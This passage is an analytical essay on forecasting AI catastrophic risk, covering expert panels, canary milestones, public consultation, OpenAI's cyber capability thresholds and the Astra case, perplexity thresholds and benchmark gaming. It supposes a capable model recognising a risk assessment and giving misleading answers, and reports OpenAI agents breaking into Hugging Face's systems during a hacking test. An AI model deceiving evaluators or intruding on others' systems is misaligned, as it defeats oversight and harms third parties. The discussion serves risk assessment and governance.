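Few people know both AI and the subject of the risk well. Jackson and colleagues expect such knowledge to spread, but panels meeting this year still face this shortage. Superforecasters might replace some of the specialists, though nobody knows whether they can judge how much an AI system helps with one technical step of an attack. SaferAI has responded by trying to save human time. Its experts work separately over several weeks, skip the steps that AI can hardly affect, and may eventually leave many estimates to simulated experts.

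Jackson and colleagues worry that simulated experts make the process circular, because AI systems would be estimating the danger of AI systems. A more capable model might recognise that it was taking part in a risk assessment and give misleading answers. Policymakers may also trust a language model's estimate less than a person's, even if it is equally accurate. Jackson and colleagues don't rule out simulated experts, but recommend combining them with human oversight.

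A more basic problem is that success on a benchmark may not carry over to real use. Groups A and B disagreed mainly about this. Jackson and colleagues suggest that modellers partly use expert judgement to make up for tests that measure the wrong thing. A larger panel might show more precisely how experts disagree about competition tasks, but it wouldn't show who is right.

The modellers largely accept the point. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about the method, they tell a commenter that relying on two benchmarks is "probably the main limitation". Some of their experts had complained that the task they saw had little to do with the step they were estimating. The modellers are now adding results from cyber ranges (practice networks that resemble real ones), records of what AI systems did during tests, and reports of actual incidents.

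Uplift studies would provide more direct evidence. Researchers give some participants an AI system, give others none, and compare how well they do. If novices completed a step 40% of the time with AI and 25% of the time without it, experts would have much less to guess. But these studies are expensive, and their results apply only to the AI system tested, which a better one may soon replace. The modellers chose benchmarks because benchmarks are cheap and work for many systems. It would make sense to save uplift studies for the few steps where expert disagreement changes the total risk estimate most.

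The same commenter guessed that asking experts directly about the final harm would work better than modelling it. Murray and colleagues concede that dividing a question too finely can make answers less accurate, but argue that a breakdown is still useful because it shows where experts disagree and which step a defender should make harder. Organisers could also ask experts to estimate the final harm before showing them any breakdown. If that estimate differed greatly from the model's, organisers would have reason to look for missing routes or overcautious estimates.

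Another difficulty is that any set of scenarios leaves others out, so many participants saw the results of such models as lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound is enough to justify action if it is already alarming, and it can help compare defences, but it can't show that an AI system is safe to release.

The estimates are also very hard to check. Insurers can compare a flood model with decades of floods, but there are no such records for AI-enabled catastrophes. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* compares its modelling to WASH-1400, a 1975 study of nuclear reactor accident risk, and says that its own first attempt shouldn't be expected to be perfect either. The comparison justifies making a first attempt, but it isn't a reason to trust the current estimates more. Engineers can identify most of the ways a reactor might fail, while AI systems change from month to month and attackers respond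 to new defences.

The modellers plan to publish predictions before uplift studies take place, so that others can compare them with the results. They also suggest checking the predictions against data on real attacks. If ransomware attacks tripled in a year, however, it would be hard to know how much of the increase was due to AI, because attackers' tools, companies' defences and the quality of reporting would also have changed. An uplift study avoids most of this problem by using a comparison group, but it can test only whether AI helps people complete a step, not how many more criminals will attempt attacks.

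## What can be done with a warning, and can the map itself do harm?

A government that has chosen a canary can start work before any AI system reaches it. Suppose the canary is the ability to exploit flaws in widely used software, and the target event is a wave of automated break-ins. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that a monitoring team could automatically collect new publications relevant to the canary in a database. Forecasters could estimate when AI will reach the canary, and researchers could check whether the graph's arrows from it are correct.

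The forecasters need a test to settle their question. In the voter-manipulation example, Cremer and Whittlestone would have specialists in language development choose the benchmarks. For computer break-ins, a testing institute could collect 50 unpublished software flaws, try every leading AI system on them, and ask forecasters when a system will first exploit half of them.

Governments can also prepare rules in advance. A ministry might draft a law that makes software companies repair serious flaws within a week, and bring it into force once a system passes the test. Cremer and Whittlestone also mention regulating research on the canary itself. This needs much better evidence. If the map is wrong, a database wastes a few salaries, but a restriction on sentiment analysis would delay harmless uses such as sorting customer complaints. The restriction would also do little to protect voters if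 sentiment analysis and persuasive bots both improved only because models were getting larger.

### Asking the people affected

Cremer and Whittlestone want warnings to reach the public as well as regulators. They propose using canaries in participatory technology assessments, which involve non-specialists in decisions about how to develop and introduce a technology. Formats include deliberative polls, scenario exercises and citizens' juries, in which a small group hears evidence and makes recommendations. Governments, companies and research groups can all run these assessments.

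A canary gives such a group something definite to discuss. For example, experts could explain to a jury that bots will probably soon hold convincing ten-minute conversations, and ask whether political campaigns should have to label them. A jury can do little with a question as broad as "What should we do about AI?"

Cremer and Whittlestone argue that ordinary people know things about using a technology that its developers don't, and often learn the technical background quickly. They cite a review of 38 international cases, but acknowledge that success is hard to measure because studies judge different procedures against different goals. They also mention an open consultation in Taiwan in which citizens took part in decisions on complex technology policy. They call it a remarkable success, but don't describe what the citizens recommended or how the government responded. The Taiwan example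 is some evidence that such consultations can work, but not that they work for technologies that don't exist yet.

The public could also help choose the target event. The canary method starts from a target event, but Cremer and Whittlestone admit that it doesn't help choose one. They suggest that people affected by AI could name the first concerns. Otherwise, a small group with a narrow perspective would probably choose, and people whose interests technology firms overlook would bear much of the harm. A panel of AI researchers might choose HLMI, while call-centre workers might choose the point at which employers can replace half of a centre's staff with AI.

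The usual objection to consultation is that it may only make a finished decision look legitimate. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that some consultations do this, and distinguish them from real participation. Involving people while they can still change the target event makes this problem less likely, but doesn't rule it out. Experts also have to turn a concern into something people can check, and may lose the most important part of it. This happened when the conditional trees study dropped the inadequate response from its question about AI lock-outs. The organisers should therefore show the final wording to the people who raised the concern.

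### Thresholds that a developer sets for itself

Some AI companies have their own version of a warning milestone, a capability threshold that commits them to stricter safeguards. OpenAI published its thresholds in December 2023 in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as a guide for spotting progress and planning the company's response.

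The framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected real-world systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI wrote these definitions and decides whether a model meets them. It based its decision about the model Astra on automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In one assessment, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that an internal advisory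 group may review such decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI doesn't mention a dependency map in its accounts of the Astra decision. The two levels, High and Critical, describe weaker and stronger forms of the same ability, so High serves as the warning for Critical. Their order is therefore fairly safe to assume, but the levels don't show what has to happen between them or how long it will take.

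OpenAI's framework ties a response to each milestone, which Cremer and Whittlestone's map does not. When a model becomes Critical, OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. A regulator could do the same by agreeing a response for each canary, but would need to choose earlier milestones, because a model that can break into well-protected systems by itself is already very close to causing the harm.

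### Seven months from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking ability on 5 February 2026, and named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, 208 days later.

Some preparation started immediately. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* reports that OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for using its models in cyber defence and began piloting "trusted access" for security work. On 29 April, OpenAI published a five-part plan for using AI in defence, which TokenFeed's *OpenAI publishes plan to protect humans from the thing OpenAI built* satirises. OpenAI also reports strengthening its safeguards with each new model, for example by adding detectors for GPT-5.6 that inspect the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse.

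These measures mainly addressed customers who might misuse a model. In July, however, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products, which it wasn't using in the test, would have prevented the break-in.

The most disruptive changes came after the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then resumed the work piece by piece. Its monitoring hadn't covered every training run and test in which models used tools, so OpenAI expanded it. The company estimates this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

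On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. The Critical rating came only 25 days after the announcement.

The February warning left time to prepare, but OpenAI spent much of that time preparing for a different route to harm from the one that caused the July incident. Experts who drew a causal graph in February might have included an arrow from internal testing to break-ins, though the connection is easier to see in hindsight. Public bodies would have had more trouble preparing in time. The ministry that needs two and a half years to confirm a milestone and train its inspectors would have completed less than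 a quarter of its preparations by July.

The seven-month figure comes from one case and measures the time between two decisions about different models, so it is not a reliable estimate of lead times in general. Both dates could have changed if OpenAI had tested its models earlier or judged them more strictly.

### What happened after September

OpenAI then began to attach conditions to training as well as release. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. By then it had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber received a Critical rating in early November, and only approved users can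 access it, according to Atom Heart Magazine's Italian report *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*.

OpenAI also wants companies to share some thresholds. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. He is OpenAI's chief scientist. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

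$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

Pachocki's approach is almost the opposite of the canary method. He expects better prediction to produce many new abilities, so he would watch that shared cause instead of any particular ability. That makes sense if abilities mostly rise together, as much of the record since 2022 suggests. But Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes him admitting that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Perplexity also doesn't reflect the large gains models make by reasoning step by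 step before they answer. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity although only one could carry out a cyberattack. Companies also measure perplexity on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity alongside other tests and having companies show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold. OpenAI writes that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it has already proposed the main measure and what the first threshold should require. If the public can only comment on the exact level, the objection that consultations legitimise a finished decision will apply too.

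*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices by developers and governments. According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Anthropic's chief executive wants laws that stop companies from training or releasing more capable systems unless they meet matching safety standards. Amodei also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new leading model can help build its successor, which would guarantee some lead time even where a map predicts very fast progress. That might give a company enough time to test a model, but it would be too short for a government to write a law.

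### Could a good map speed up AI?

A map that shows regulators which milestone makes many others possible also shows developers where to invest. Cremer and Whittlestone think their method would probably highlight important research projects and improve the field's roadmap, and they advise caution. They weigh this drawback against the chance to debate and shape AI's effects in advance, and expect the benefits to be larger, especially for people who currently have little say.

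They also argue that researchers already use implicit maps when they choose between projects, which strengthens the reply. If so, developers would learn less from a published map than the public, who have no map. This is probably true of the HLMI map. Companies didn't need it to learn that AI systems had poor memories, because their own researchers were among the people complaining about the problem.

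The argument that developers already know what a map would show is less convincing when the map is new and detailed. Pooling the knowledge of several disciplines is supposed to reveal connections that no single expert sees, and a developer may not have seen them either. A more accurate and specific map is more useful both as a warning and as a research plan.

Whether publishing a map helps depends partly on how it changes the lead time. Suppose a milestone would arrive three years before the break-ins, but without a map the ministry would take a year to realise that it mattered, leaving two years to prepare. With a map, the ministry could start at once. If the map also helped developers move faster, so that the break-ins came eight months sooner, the ministry would have two years and four months. That is four months more than without the map, but still two months less than it needs. If the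 break-ins came more than a year sooner, the ministry would have less time than without the map. Nobody has measured how much earlier a real map of AI lets governments prepare, or how much it speeds up development.

### Which maps should stay private?

Restricting a map is most justified when it shows a small group how to cause serious harm. A list of the obstacles that keep criminals from automating break-ins could help them directly, whereas the node "concept formation" is too vague to help anyone build HLMI. The organisers could publish the target event and the monitoring results, but show the arrows and the reasons for them only to vetted reviewers. OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra, planning to release the model widely but give its most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers.

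OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures is a weak argument for publishing every map. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures help competitors, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that OpenAI made a real sacrifice and thanks the company for it. But perplexity figures mainly show competitors how much progress OpenAI has made, while a good dependency map could also show them how to make the same progress.

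Keeping a map secret has drawbacks too, because fewer people can find its mistakes. The British COVID-19 models left out care-home agency staff, an omission that many outsiders could have pointed out. If an AI company kept its map private, outsiders also couldn't tell whether the company had left out a milestone that would have delayed a profitable release. And a secret map can't start the public debate that Cremer and Whittlestone want.

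Even a public map is of little use if companies keep their best models internal, because the public then can't see which milestones AI has reached. Independent evaluators with "employee-like access", as Amodei proposes, would help. They could also review private maps, if they were free to publish their criticisms.

### When companies train for the milestone

Publishing a milestone can also make it less informative. Companies already train models to do well on prominent benchmarks, and a milestone that regulators watch would be prominent too. Suppose a regulator treats finishing a fifty-step task as a sign that a system has good long-term memory. A company could train a model on thousands of similar tasks until it passed, without improving its memory much. The regulator would then wrongly expect advances in tutoring and paperwork.

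The damage depends on why the milestone was informative. If better memory makes planning easier, it will still do so when a company has worked on memory deliberately, and the only damage is that the test becomes less reliable. But a milestone that gives warning only through a shared cause can lose all its value. In the earlier example of continued scaling, seeing AI repair software raised the probability that AI could read medical scans from 0.5 to 0.65. If a company trained so hard for software repair that it would succeed with or without further scaling, that success would leave the probability at 0.5.

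A test can also lose value by accident. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material during training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination probably doesn't explain its whole advantage. Newer problems solve this only for a while, because later models may train on them too. The new test is also internal, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

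Using several tests makes it harder to train for all of them. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra specialised for security work. Atom Heart Magazine reports that it solved all 11 scenarios in one outside evaluation, while Astra solved 8. On another test, GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges and Astra solved 96. The second difference is small, but a regulator who saw only the first test would have thought the specialised model was clearly stronger.

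Thresholds that trigger costly safeguards give companies an incentive to understate what their models can do. For example, a company that has to pause training if its model scores above 80% may prefer to report 78%. It could test the model without the best available tools, give it less time, or postpone the test until after a release. Regulators can make this harder by having independent evaluators choose the tools, time limit and test date.
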